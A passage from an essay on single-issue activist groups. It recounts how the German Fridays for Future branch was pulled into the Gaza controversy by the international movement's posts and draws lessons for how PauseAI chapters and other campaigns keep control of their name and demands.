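Extinction Rebellion's American activists could vote on their demands, but the German branch of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg started in 2018, was held responsible for a statement it hadn't seen.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza, Fridays for Future's international Instagram account accused Israel of genocide and "75 years of oppression and ethnic cleansing". It also criticised the Western media. The Local's *Climate group's Israel-Hamas posts cause uproar in Germany* (2023) noted that the post didn't mention the Hamas attack. On 26 October the German branch wrote that the international account "does not speak for us". The branch told The Irish Times (*Pressure builds on German Fridays for Future over Thunberg Gaza claims*, 2023) that nobody had informed it in advance. Luisa Neubauer,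 its best-known activist, said that national groups organised themselves.

The German branch had already distanced itself from the international Twitter account in January 2023, when the account accused Israel of apartheid and wrote "Yallah Intifada!". A conservative politician had called on Neubauer by name to reject the posts, as Jüdische Allgemeine's *Fridays for Future's Tweets against Israel* describes. The branch now had to distance itself again, and it did so a third time in November after Thunberg told a climate rally in Amsterdam that there was "no climate justice on occupied land".

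The German newspaper TAZ still asked whether the branch could really show solidarity with Jews while it belonged to a movement with this record. Other critics wanted the branch to change its name. Neubauer refused, telling Der Spiegel that this would be "symbolic politics", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Neubauer sticks to the name "Fridays for Future"*.

Many activists elsewhere thought it was the Germans who had abandoned the movement's principles. "We have always been political, because we have always been a movement for justice," the Swedish branch wrote, as quoted in *Thunberg reiterates support for Palestinians after criticism*. The international group also argued that Gaza was connected to the climate, since wars produce emissions and ruin land. This argument could convince someone who joined to demand climate justice, but might not convince someone who joined to get coal power stations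 closed.

The quarrel harmed the Germans' work abroad. In Table.Media's *Neubauer* (2023), Neubauer said that the Austrian, Swiss and French groups were close to the German position but most of the international climate movement was not. German activists had been good at opening up space for protest at UN climate conferences. She said any cooperation would now start with explanation and mediation, and a two-week conference leaves little time for that.

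It is harder to say how much damage the posts did in Germany. DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024) called them perhaps the most serious blow to the movement there. Some local groups had dissolved, and almost two-thirds of Germans surveyed in November 2023 said Fridays for Future had failed. But the school strikes had peaked some years earlier, and people were more worried about war, inflation and immigration than about the climate.

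In early 2024 the German branch chose to partner with the union ver.di, supporting strikes by its public transport workers and joining it in calling for better buses and trains. The protest researcher Dieter Rucht expected them to cooperate on little else and saw no conflict of interest. More passengers on public transport mean lower emissions and more work for ver.di's members, so neither organisation had to adopt the other's politics.

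PauseAI's charter should make a surprise statement by one of its chapters less likely, but it doesn't cover PauseAI US, which uses the same name. If PauseAI US's leaders took a position on a war, PauseAI UK could truthfully say that they didn't speak for it, but it might have to keep saying so, as the Germans did.

### Which demands survived

The demand to stay out of Iraq was harmed least by its alliance. The Muslim Association's cause had equal billing for one day, on leaflets that each organisation wrote for itself. The Stop the War Coalition could have gone back to a single slogan at its next march. The German climate activists' partnership with ver.di was similarly limited, and its one joint demand also served their climate goals.

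The feminists also kept demanding a civil rights law. By working separately, they could keep their own wording, but they had no control over the policy, and their stronger adversaries used some of that wording to promote obscenity law. A pause group in this position would need to oppose the weaker bill publicly, even if the bill's preamble included the group's own evidence.

Extinction Rebellion's American branch changed its demands by a proper vote, for reasons that many members found compelling. It kept the first three demands, but people who wanted only those three no longer had a place in the group. The German branch of Fridays for Future changed nothing and was still drawn into an argument about Gaza, because it shared a name with people it couldn't overrule. A single-issue group can leave a joint march more easily than it can give up its own name or list of demands.
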